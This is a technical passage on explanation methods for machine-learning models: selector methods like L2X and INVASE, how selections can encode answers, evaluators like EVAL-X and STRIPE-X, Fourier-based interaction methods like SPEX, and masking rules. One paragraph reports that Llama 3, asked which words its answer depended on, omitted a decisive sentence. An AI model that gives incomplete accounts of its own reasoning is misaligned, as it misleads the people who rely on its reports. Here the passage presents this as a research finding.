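If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of ε is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the prompt is. There is also a proof that no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it must also compute the derivatives.

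In Liaw and colleagues' small experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question from 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. They computed that passage's score exactly and estimated the scores of the other 11. The estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method with the same number of sketches. The Taylor terms shrank over the four orders measured, as stability requires. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that with 12 passages it may be faster to hide each one in turn.

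Like AttriBoT, the method reduces the compute needed for occlusion scores but does not make them better at predicting the output when a mask hides several passages. In a prompt with thousands of passages, some of which repeat each other, it could quickly and accurately give the evidence behind the answer an occlusion score of zero, because hiding one copy leaves the others in place.

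## Why do L2X and INVASE fall outside the test?

L2X and INVASE return a set of features without scores, so a tester has nothing to add up. This would be true even if both methods always picked the right features. Since 2021, researchers have also shown that both can select features that don't support the prediction at all.

### How the two methods choose features

L2X and INVASE each train two neural networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole input and picks features. The predictor receives only those features and is trained to give the right answer from them.

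Chen and colleagues train L2X by repeating four steps:

1. The selector gives each feature of the input a weight.
2. The software draws k features at random, favouring those with larger weights.
3. It sets all other features to zero and passes the result to the predictor, which outputs a probability for each class.
4. It adjusts both networks to bring these probabilities closer to the ones that the model under explanation gives for the full input.

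The user fixes k in advance, and it is the same for every input. Training maximises

average of [sum over classes y of p(y | full input) × log q(y | selected features)]

where p is the model's probability and q is the predictor's. The average runs over inputs and random draws. After training, L2X explains an input with a single run of the selector and reports the k features with the largest weights.

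INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, has no fixed k. Its selector gives every feature its own probability of selection, and the software tosses a weighted coin for each one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective, which training maximises, as

average of [log q(y | selected features) − log b(y | full input) − λ × number of selected features]

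Here y is the true label from the data. The baseline b is a third network that takes the whole input. It makes training less noisy but doesn't change which selector and predictor are best. The constant λ is a penalty for each selected feature, so selecting one more is worthwhile only if it raises the log-probability of the true label by more than λ. One patient's explanation may therefore contain two features and another's ten.

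L2X and INVASE also use different labels. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X's objective is a lower bound on a likelihood whose labels come from the classifier being explained. INVASE uses real labels. If a hospital's model relies on the wrong symptoms, L2X should find those symptoms, while INVASE should find the ones that predict the disease. INVASE can explain a model if it is trained on labels from that model, but with real labels there is no fixed model to supply the outputs v(S) for a masked-output test.

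### Forcing a selection into additive form

Suppose the explanation of a flu prediction is the set "sneeze" and "headache". This implies that these two symptoms alone lead to about the same answer as the full record. That describes only one row of the table of 2^d masked outputs, so we can't use it to predict what the model would output for "headache" alone.

One small model adds 3 for feature A, 2 for feature B and 1 for feature C. Another adds 5 if A and B are both present, and 1 for C. Both output 6 on the full input and 5 when only A and B remain. No other pair gives an output as close to 6, so A and B are the best pair to select in both models. But when only A remains, the first model outputs 3 and the second outputs 0.

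Neither network inside L2X reliably predicts the model's output on every mask. The selector's weights only control the random draws of masks, and adding 10 to every weight would leave those draws unchanged. The predictor accepts any mask as input, and Covert and colleagues point out that it is implicitly a surrogate for the model. But it is trained jointly with the selector and only on the masks that the selector draws, so its outputs on other masks are unreliable. Chen and colleagues list L2X as the only non-additive method of the seven they compare and consider this an advantage.

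A tester could still compute an R² for a selection by giving every selected feature the same score and the rest a score of 0. The first of the two models is a fair test of this because it is exactly additive. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 with a base of 0 predict all eight of its outputs, so any shortfall in R² comes from the selection's lack of individual scores, not from interactions.

With all eight masks counted equally, the variance of the output is (3² + 2² + 1²)/4 = 14/4. With the best base, the mean squared error is a quarter of the summed squared differences between the assigned scores and the true ones. Therefore

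R² = 1 − [(3 − score of A)² + (2 − score of B)² + (1 − score of C)²] / 14

| Features selected | Best common score | Summed squared differences | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 | 12.5/14 ≈ 0.89 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |
| none (true scores 3, 2, 1) | – | 0 | 1 |

Selecting all three features gives a lower R² than selecting two, because the common score then has to fit C as well.

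These figures are upper limits because they use the best base and common score, which neither method reports and which can only be found by running the model on masked inputs. If the tester instead uses a base of 0 and adds 1 for each selected feature that a mask keeps, selecting A and B gives an R² of −0.57, although this count has a correlation of 0.94 with the real outputs.

### Which few features suffice?

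A low R² should not count against L2X or INVASE, because neither method is meant to predict masked outputs. Both are meant to select a few features that are enough to reproduce the model's answer. Chen and colleagues proved that an ideal L2X selector picks, for each input, the k features that make the model's answer least surprising on average to someone who sees only those features.

A short selection of words is useful to a reader with little time. In the 2018 L2X experiments on film reviews, the original model gave the same classification from ten selected words as from the full review in over 90% of cases. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who saw full reviews. These checks are similar to the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues.

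A set can also convey something that additive scores can't. For the image model that needs three patches together, the best additive summary has an R² of only 0.43, but naming the three patches fully specifies what suffices.

Duplicates are a bigger problem. In the earlier example of two sentences that both date a bridge, L2X with k = 1 will select only one of them. A reader may wrongly conclude that deleting that sentence would change the model's answer.

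### How a selection can encode the answer

A selection is useful only if the selected features contain the evidence, and joint training doesn't guarantee this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case. A selector reads a film review, works out the sentiment, and then selects a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor learns what each mark means and can then recover the selector's verdict every time, although punctuation carries no sentiment. In this failure, known as encoding, the choice of features signals the answer, whatever the features contain.

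Jethani and colleagues proved in 2021 that the training objective rewards encoding. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the selector can assign a different feature to each class and select that feature for every input in the class. The predictor can then identify the class from the selected feature without error. Because each extra feature adds a penalty of λ, the best solution never selects more than one feature per input. L2X has no such penalty, but it can learn the same encoding when k is small.

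In an experiment with L2X on the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each, the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel (k = 1). The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the pixel's position must have signalled the digit.

A second theorem covers features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the relevant evidence, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin value to select only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The best solution under the objective therefore leaves troponin out of every explanation, although troponin matters for every patient.

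### EVAL-X and REAL-X

This kind of encoding works only if the predictor has learned the selector's code. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which passes the selected features to a separate predictor, the evaluator. They train the evaluator on inputs with random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2, so it cannot adapt to any selector. With ideal training, it outputs the true probability of each label given the values of the visible features. If accuracy drops sharply when the evaluator replaces the method's own predictor, the selection may be encoding the answer.

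REAL-X builds the same idea into the explanation method. It trains its predictor on random masks, so the predictor no longer adapts to the selector. It trains the selector to find a small set of features from which that predictor does well. Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly. They used it to check that any improvement came from separating the two.

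| Method | MNIST accuracy with its own predictor | MNIST accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A network that saw all the pixels reached 97.8% accuracy. L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. However, Jethani and colleagues chose the smallest k that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the full network's, which favours encoding. The result doesn't show how L2X would do with 50 or 100 pixels.

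INVASE's drop is harder to interpret. The method selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, apparently because it optimises poorly when there are many features. Selections that vary so little can't encode much, so some of the drop may come from the evaluator, which has to handle every possible mask, while INVASE's predictor can specialise in a few.

On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays, with 1 as the best rank. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X makes clearly better selections, but it still returns a set without scores, so the masked-output test doesn't apply to it either.

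An encoding can pass EVAL-X if it uses a code the evaluator has already learned. Hsia and colleagues selected the words in a film review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the model predicted. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, against 92.5% for the original model. The selection used nothing about the model except its predicted label, so it can't explain how the model arrived at that label.

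### Label leakage

Attribution scores can become similarly one-sided when a user selects features by score. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. SHAP and LIME score features for one class at a time, and those that count against the class get low or negative scores. A user who keeps only the highest-scoring features therefore discards the evidence against the class. In the paper's example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note implies a 55% chance of readmission, but without the word "denies" the chance may appear to be 80%.

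If the scores are for the true label, the selected features can predict the labels better than the whole input does. A selection made without access to the labels can't do this on average. Scores for the model's predicted class avoid that problem, but they can still make an individual prediction look more certain than it is.

The proposed remedy is to prefer features that preserve the probabilities of all classes. SHAP-KL, a variant of SHAP, and REAL-X both do this. A masked-output test of the full list of scores avoids this particular problem because the negative score for "denies" stays in the sum.

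### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) replaced the collection of examples with a general definition. A selection encodes if knowing which features the selector chose provides information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide.

In one of their examples, a, b and c are fair coin tosses. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector picks a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows only the value of a can guess the label with 70% accuracy, because a matters only half of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5). Someone who also knows that the selector picked a can infer that c is 1, which raises the accuracy to 90%. Selecting c as well would remove this encoding, because the explanation would then show everything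 that the choice depends on.

Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But a user who limits the number of features may put that score out of reach, and an encoding selection can then beat one that doesn't encode. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice adds about the label)

They set α to 20. The three-coin example gives these scores, where EVAL-X is the average log-probability of the label and higher is better:

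| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus a or b depending on c | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a or b depending on c | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Ignoring all the features and giving each label a probability of 1/2 also scores −0.69. A selection that doesn't encode can't score lower than that, so a lower STRIPE-X score is a sign of encoding. In practice, trained models estimate both terms, and errors in those models can make the test's result wrong.

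REAL-X shares EVAL-X's weakness because it trains its selector against the same kind of predictor. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a simulation, it made the encoding choice on at least 80% of the inputs. It did so on every image in an image task where they limited it to one patch. Training the predictor on random masks removes the private code between the selector and predictor, but a selector limited to one feature still does better by leaving out c.

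Language models can also write explanations that encode. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment and for every word that its selection depended on. On more than 70% of the data, it listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the second sentence, even though that sentence determines which adjective applies to the film. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Llama 3 is old by 2026 standards, so current models may behave differently.

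### Results from 2025 and 2026

Text researchers have trained selectors and predictors jointly since 2016, and they face a related problem called degeneration, in which the predictor learns trivial patterns that happen to distinguish one class's selected snippets from another's. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) attributes this to spurious correlations and finds them a risk even in clean datasets. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that the problem is worse when the networks are pre-trained language models, which often select many meaningless tokens.

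*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) measured how often each method selects a switch feature, which affects the label only through the range its value falls in, as troponin and c do. In three synthetic datasets, the sign of one feature determines which of the others matter, so every explanation should include that feature. INVASE selected it about 51% of the time, L2X about 58%, and REAL-X always.

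INVASE's figure is close to the theoretical prediction. Hidden features become zero, so the predictor can learn to treat a zero in the switch's place as a code for one of the switch's two ranges. The selector then needs to show the switch only when it is in the other range. In general, these methods can hide a switch at least as often as its most common range occurs, with no loss of accuracy. A switch in the same range for 90% of patients could therefore be missing from 90% of explanations.

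Ellinson and colleagues' method, also called Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but fills hidden features with random values from the data, so the predictor has no zeros to decode. Its median rate of finding the switch was 100%. Training and explanation took about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. The proof that leakage is impossible assumes that the method hides each feature completely or not at all, and that the replacement values fit the visible features. The working version relaxes both conditions, though they found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features.

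Ellinson and colleagues state that REAL-X avoids leakage, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The findings probably differ because REAL-X could select as many features as it needed in the 2026 tests, but only one in the 2024 tests.

Random replacement doesn't remove the incentive to encode under such a limit either. In the three-coin example, suppose the selector may show one coin and the predictor receives random values for the other two. Showing a or b depending on c gives an average log-probability of −0.51, while always showing a gives −0.61, so joint training would still favour the selection that depends on c without showing it.

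### Scores can encode too

Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 that a network trained to output additive scores could also encode the model's output in those scores. Suppose the 3-2-1 model has a fourth feature, D, with no effect. A network could compute the full output, 6, and assign all of it to D. With a base of 0, these scores satisfy efficiency.

On random masks, however, these scores predict the output badly, with an R² of −2.57 over all masks. They predict that hiding D will lower the output by 6 and that hiding A will change nothing. In fact, hiding D changes nothing and hiding A lowers the output by 3. A jointly trained predictor could learn to decode the score on D, but the masked-output test only adds up scores and compares the sums with the model's real outputs.

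## What if no additive explanation can fit the model?

In the experiments on film reviews and reading questions, even the best additive scores left 16% to 71% of the variation in the model's output unexplained, almost entirely because of interactions between features. Splitting v into Fourier terms gives the exact size of the unexplained part and suggests how an explanation could cover some of it by scoring groups of features.

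### Fourier terms and the additive ceiling

Give each feature a sign, +1 if the mask keeps it and −1 if the mask hides it. The Fourier term (or parity term) for a set T is the product of the signs of the features in T. It equals +1 when the mask hides an even number of those features and −1 when it hides an odd number. The term for the empty set is always 1. Exactly one weighted sum of the 2^d terms reproduces the whole table of outputs:

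v(S) = sum over all sets T of F(T) × (product of the signs in T)

F(T) = average over all masks of v(S) × (product of the signs in T)

When all masks count equally, the product of two different terms averages to zero, and the square of any term is 1. The cross-products therefore disappear from the variance:

variance of v = sum of F(T)² over all non-empty sets T

An additive summary contains only the constant and the single-feature terms, because a feature contributes its score × (1 + sign)/2. Adjusting the scores can remove the error in those terms, but the terms for larger sets stay in the error whatever the scores are. The highest R² that an additive summary can reach is therefore

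additive ceiling = (sum of F(T)² over single features) / (sum of F(T)² over all non-empty sets)

Kang and colleagues derive this from Parseval's identity, the general form of the variance formula above. Banzhaf values reach the ceiling because each is twice its feature's F. Under another mask distribution, the terms no longer average out this way, and the ceiling is different.

For "not good", F is −1 for "not", 0 for "good" and −1 for the pair. The variance is 1 + 1 = 2, and the single words account for half of it, so the maximum R² is 0.5, as found earlier.

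Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, use the same terms to split a model into a readable part, containing the terms a person is willing to look at, and an unreadable remainder. They also prove that an explanation method can't always be interpretable, efficient and consistent at once. "Efficient" means exact on the input it explains, and "consistent" means that the explanation stays the same for every masked version of the input. The proof is that a single explanation that is exact on every mask copies the model's table of outputs, so it can't be simple unless the model is.

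In their example, a model recommends 4 units of insulin and assigns scores of 1, 1 and 2 to three test results. A doctor asks what it would recommend without the third result. The scores imply 2 units, but the model might output 3, with a new explanation that assigns 1.5 to each of the other two results.

### Two models with low ceilings

Suppose a model outputs 1 only if all of n features are present. Its output is the product of (1 + sign)/2 over the n features, and multiplying this out gives 2^n terms with the same coefficient, 1/2^n. Of the 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, n contain a single feature, so the additive ceiling is

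n / (2^n − 1)

Features with no effect contribute no terms, so they leave the ceiling unchanged. An explanation that also scores pairs or triples has a higher ceiling, because its share of the variance includes their terms:

| Features the model needs | Single features only | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

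The earlier limit for k copies of a fact has the same form, because that model's output is 0 only if all k copies are hidden.

An additive explanation fits an exclusive-or even less well. This model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, so v = 1/2 − 1/2 × (product of the two signs). All of the variation comes from the interaction between the two features, so the additive ceiling is 0, and the best additive summary predicts 1/2 for every mask. Occlusion gives each feature a score of −1, which correctly predicts the effect of hiding one feature, but its summary predicts 2 for the empty input and has an R² of −3.

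Double negatives come close to this pattern. "Her acting never fails to impress" is favourable. Removing "never" makes it unfavourable, and removing "fails" as well makes it roughly favourable again.

### Do additive explanations get worse as features are added?

*Sum-of-Parts* argues that some models cannot be fit by any additive explanation. It measures the absolute error of the summed scores when sets of features are added to an empty input and when they are deleted from the full one. It then totals each error over all 2^d sets. For a model that needs all d of its features, the smallest possible deletion total grows by a factor of about 1.94 with each added feature. The paper computed these totals for up to 20 features and conjectures that the exponential growth continues.

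The total error does grow as conjectured. For even d, it is smallest when each feature gets a score of 2/d, and that minimum is C(d, d/2) − 1. With 20 features, the minimum is 184,755 over 1,048,576 sets, an average of 0.18 per set, compared with 0.31 for four features. The total grows because each added feature doubles the number of sets.

Much of that error also comes from using the full input as the base. Deleting any feature lowers this model's output by 1, and deleting more changes nothing further, so an additive explanation that must be exact on the full input fits badly. One that starts from the empty input fits very well. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores of zero give a total insertion error of at most 1.

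The paper's other example is stronger evidence. Divide the features into three equal parts. The model adds 1 to its output if parts one and two are complete, and another 1 if parts two and three are complete. *Sum-of-Parts* derives a lower bound on the total insertion error and finds that it too grows exponentially. The Fourier terms give an additive ceiling of

3m / (4^m + 2^m − 2)

where m is the number of features in each part. The ceiling is 0.75 with three features, 0.33 with six and 0.13 with nine. Here R² does support the claim, even though the average error shrinks because the output is nearly always 0.

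Two group scores of 1, one for each pair of parts, fit this model exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* proves more generally that if a model is a sum of m products of features, m groups are enough for zero error. The difficulty with real networks is finding the groups, which aren't known in advance.

### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

One approach is to score every group up to a maximum size ℓ. The summary then adds up the scores of all groups that the mask keeps whole. Tsai and colleagues choose the scores by the same kind of regression that produces Shapley and Banzhaf values, minimising

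sum over masks S of weight(S) × (v(S) − sum of the scores of groups T inside S with |T| ≤ ℓ)²

The empty group acts as the base. The weights must be positive, and they may be infinite only for the empty and full inputs.

The four fairness axioms extend to groups. The dummy axiom now gives a score of zero to any group that contains a feature with no effect, and efficiency requires all the group scores to add up to v(N) − v(nothing). Many different sets of group scores satisfy the axioms, whereas only the Shapley value does for single features. Earlier researchers added more axioms to narrow the solutions to one. Tsai and colleagues instead require the scores to solve the regression above, and prove that exactly one solution then satisfies all four axioms, which they call Faith-Shap. It weights the masks with the Shapley weights, and with ℓ = 1 it is the Shapley value.

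The Faith-Shap paper compares its index with the Shapley-Taylor index, which satisfies the same four axioms plus an extra one. In its example, a team has up to 11 people. Each person adds 1 to the output and each pair subtracts 0.2 through friction, except that a person working alone produces nothing. A team of five produces 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 3, and the full team produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. When the explanation includes pairs, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to generate the outputs. The Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to every person and every pair. It scores each person only by what that person produces alone, which is zero. The pair scores must then add up to the full team's output of zero, and because they must all be equal, each is zero.

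Replacing efficiency with a group version of 2-efficiency gives a different unique solution, Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all masks equally. The theorem requires at least three features. Faith-Banzhaf keeps every Fourier term for sets of up to ℓ features and drops the rest, so under this weighting it has the highest R² possible for groups of up to ℓ features.

The image model that needs all three patches shows how much pairs can add:

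| Explanation | Base | Score per patch | Score per pair | Predictions with 0, 1, 2 and 3 patches kept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0 | 0.33 | – | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −0.90 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 0, −0.17, 0.17, 1 | 0.81 |
| Banzhaf | −0.25 | 0.25 | – | −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125, −0.125, 0.125, 0.875 | 0.86 |

Scoring pairs of patches removes most of the error, but it makes the individual scores harder to interpret. Both group methods give each patch a negative score, although no patch ever lowers this model's output. The negative scores only compensate for pair scores that are too high when two patches are present. A reader who looked at the patch scores alone would wrongly conclude that the patches lower the output.

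Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that Shapley values can settle every question about a class of models if and only if none of the models has interactions. They also prove that Faith-Shap with groups of up to k features can do so if and only if none of the models has interactions among more than k features. Their proof assumes that the removal rule averages over values of the hidden features that fit the visible ones.

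They also propose checking whether an additive model trained on the same data can match the original model's accuracy, and being wary of SHAP if it can't. They found a large accuracy gap on a bird classification task. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because they also show that when features are correlated, an additive model can represent some functions that have interactions as they define them. The check also covers a whole dataset, whereas the additive ceiling applies to one prediction.

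Scoring every group soon becomes impractical. An input with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five features.

### How SPEX finds the large terms

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids this list by assuming that only a few Fourier terms are large. Recent work on language models gives this assumption some support. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to approximate the output on all masked inputs with minimal error. Three percent is about 31 groups with ten features but still far too many to list with 1,000, so SPEX needs far greater sparsity.

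*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) summarises the theoretical conditions for sparse interactions. One is that the model doesn't rely on interactions among very many features. Another is that the average output falls steadily as more features are hidden. "Not good" breaks the second condition because its average output rises from −2 to 1 when one word is hidden, then falls to 0 when both are hidden.

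SPEX works as follows:

1. It gives each feature a random code of eight bits and builds 256 masks, one for each possible eight-bit pattern. A mask keeps a feature if the feature's code and the mask's pattern have an odd number of ones in common.
2. It runs the model on these masks and applies the Fourier formula to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 totals. Each of the 2^d terms of v falls into exactly one total, so if few terms are large, many totals contain just one large term.
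3. To identify that term, it repeats the runs with a chosen set of features flipped in every mask, from kept to hidden or the reverse. The term changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of its features. For the pair "never" and "fails", flipping "never" reverses the sign, but flipping both words doesn't.
4. It subtracts each term it has identified from the totals. A total that contained two large terms may then contain only one, so the search can continue.

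Flipping one feature at a time would identify any term, but it would take d repetitions. SPEX needs only about 5 × log₂(d) because it uses a BCH code to choose which features to flip together. A BCH code is an error-correcting code, which adds check bits to a message so that a receiver can locate a few wrong bits. Kang and colleagues start with a message of d zeros and use the observed sign changes as its check bits. The decoder looks for the few zeros that would have to be ones for the check bits to match, and these are the features in the term. Decoding succeeds if the number of features in the term plus the number of misread signs is at most five.

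For a text of 1,000 words, SPEX uses 55 flipped sets and the original masks. It does this with three independent sets of codes, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs.

The resulting explanations can be short. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX kept 82 terms on average and still predicted masked outputs better than a method that scores each word separately. But a rule that is easy to state may have many Fourier terms. The model that needs ten features has 1,024 equally small terms, so SPEX would have no large ones to find, even though a single group score describes the model perfectly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

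The search uses Fourier terms rather than group scores because small errors in the outputs stay small in the Fourier terms, whereas converting to group scores can amplify them. Software can still convert the Fourier terms to group scores after the search.

In one case study, Kang and colleagues checked SPEX's scores by deleting part of the prompt. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and Llama-3.2-3B answered it correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, consistent with the negative scores, even though the sentence is a reason to give the correct answer.

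### Decision trees as a cheaper route

*ProxySPEX* reduces the number of model runs by also using the fact that large groups of features that matter usually contain smaller groups that matter. The paper tested this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When a group was among the largest terms, on average more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one of its features were also among the largest.

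Decision trees suit this structure because they split on one feature at a time. If "never" has an effect by itself, a tree can split on it first and then fit a different effect for "fails" on each side. ProxySPEX draws random masks, runs the model on the masked inputs, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier terms directly from the trees, keeps the largest, and optionally refits their sizes by regression.

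The tests covered four datasets:

- 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, with DistilBERT
- 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences of source text, with a small Llama model
- 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, also with a small Llama model
- 50 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The features are 48 image patches and the words of the caption, 60 to 85 in all.

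On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's. As the number of runs grew, the lasso stopped improving, as the additive ceiling implies, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the model runs. The speedup was smaller, roughly threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. On the reviews and the photographs, about 200 terms were enough to match the R² of the full set.

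The trees do poorly when large groups of features affect the output but smaller subsets of those groups don't. *ProxySPEX* reports this for a synthetic model built from ten random five-feature parity terms. The same problem occurs with an exclusive-or of two features. Splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce the error, so there is no basis for choosing either as the first split.

ProxySHAP, the tree-based estimator of Thies and colleagues, also gives Shapley and Banzhaf scores for groups of features. ProxySPEX can take time proportional to 4^depth to extract terms from a tree. Thies and colleagues derived an exact formula that needs only one pass over the tree for each group. A group can have a non-zero score only if all of its features appear on one path from the root to a leaf, which rules out most groups immediately.

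Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated the exact group scores more accurately than ProxySPEX and an established regression method, KernelSHAP-IQ, with both few and many runs. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for neural networks. These comparisons measure distance from the exact scores, not how well the scores predict masked outputs. For CLIP, where exact scores weren't available, Thies and colleagues measured that prediction using R², and ProxySHAP again did better than ProxySPEX.

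The correction for the differences between the trees and the model helps with single features but becomes noisier for groups. For Shapley scores of groups of k features, its variance is at most on the order of d^(k−1)/m, where d is the number of features and m is the number of masks. With 100 features and 5,000 masks, d^(k−1)/m is 0.02 for pairs but 2 for triples. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than d^(k−1). On CLIP, the correction made the computation take about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

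### The cost in readability

An explanation with 200 terms can be shorter than an additive one, which has 400 scores for a 400-word review. For a question with 70 source sentences, however, 200 terms are nearly three times as many as the additive scores, and each is harder to understand. The effect of hiding one sentence depends on every term that contains it. A parity term also changes sign each time the mask hides another of its features, which is not how people usually think about evidence. Converting one parity term for five features into scores for groups that must be present together produces 31 group scores and a constant.

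Kang and colleagues concede that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and *ProxySPEX* says that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, are more critical, although Yu is a co-author of both SPEX and ProxySPEX. They grade explanation methods on five levels of evidence and judge that SPEX partly meets three, including faithfulness to the model. They find no evidence that different users would understand its output the same way, or that it has led to a discovery confirmed by a new experiment. They write that even researchers still find complex interactions between words difficult to interpret.

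This objection matters less when software uses the terms. From a list of Fourier terms, a program can calculate Shapley or Banzhaf values without running the model again. It can also search for the set of features whose removal would change the output most, so nobody has to read 200 terms to find it. In *ProxySPEX*, the sets chosen this way changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by the lasso.

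A human reader may need only a few of the largest groups. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the largest three-sentence term that SPEX found contained exactly the three sentences that people had marked as the evidence for the answer.

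## Does the verdict depend on how features are masked?

The same scores for the same prediction can pass the masked-output test under one removal rule and fail it under another.

### Four kinds of removal rule

Covert and colleagues list 14 ways of removing a feature from a model. Four kinds cover the methods discussed so far:

| Removal rule | Value of v(S) | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | The output when zero, a grey patch or a mask token replaces each hidden feature | Occlusion, RISE, LIME for images |
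| Marginal | The average output when the hidden values come from random rows of the data, whatever the kept values are | Kernel SHAP |
| Conditional | The average output when the hidden values come from cases that share the kept values | SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it |
| Training on masked inputs | The output of a network that has learned to predict from masked inputs | L2X, REAL-X, INVASE |

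SHAP appears twice because its definition and its usual software use different rules. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with the conditional rule, which is hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP uses the marginal rule as an approximation. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise they lead to different Shapley values, so two people can correctly calculate "SHAP values" for the same prediction and get different results.

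Some masking rules don't fully remove a feature. Blurring an image leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. LIME's software for tabular data replaces a hidden category with a random one that differs from the original, so the replacement still depends on the value it is supposed to hide. For a yes/no feature, hiding a yes means changing it to a no.

### A copied feature

This example shows how much the results of two masking rules can differ. A model has two features, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both average 0. Both equal 1 for the input being explained. An attribution gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, with a base of 0.

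| Features kept | Marginal output | Conditional output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R² of the prediction | 1 | −1/3 | |

The rules differ only when x1 is hidden and x2 is kept. The marginal rule replaces x1 with random values from the data, which average 0. The conditional rule uses only cases where x2 equals 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of them. Under the conditional rule, the prediction is therefore wrong by 1 on this mask only. The conditional outputs have a mean of 3/4, and their squared deviations from it sum to 3/4, so R² is 1 − 1/(3/4) = −1/3.

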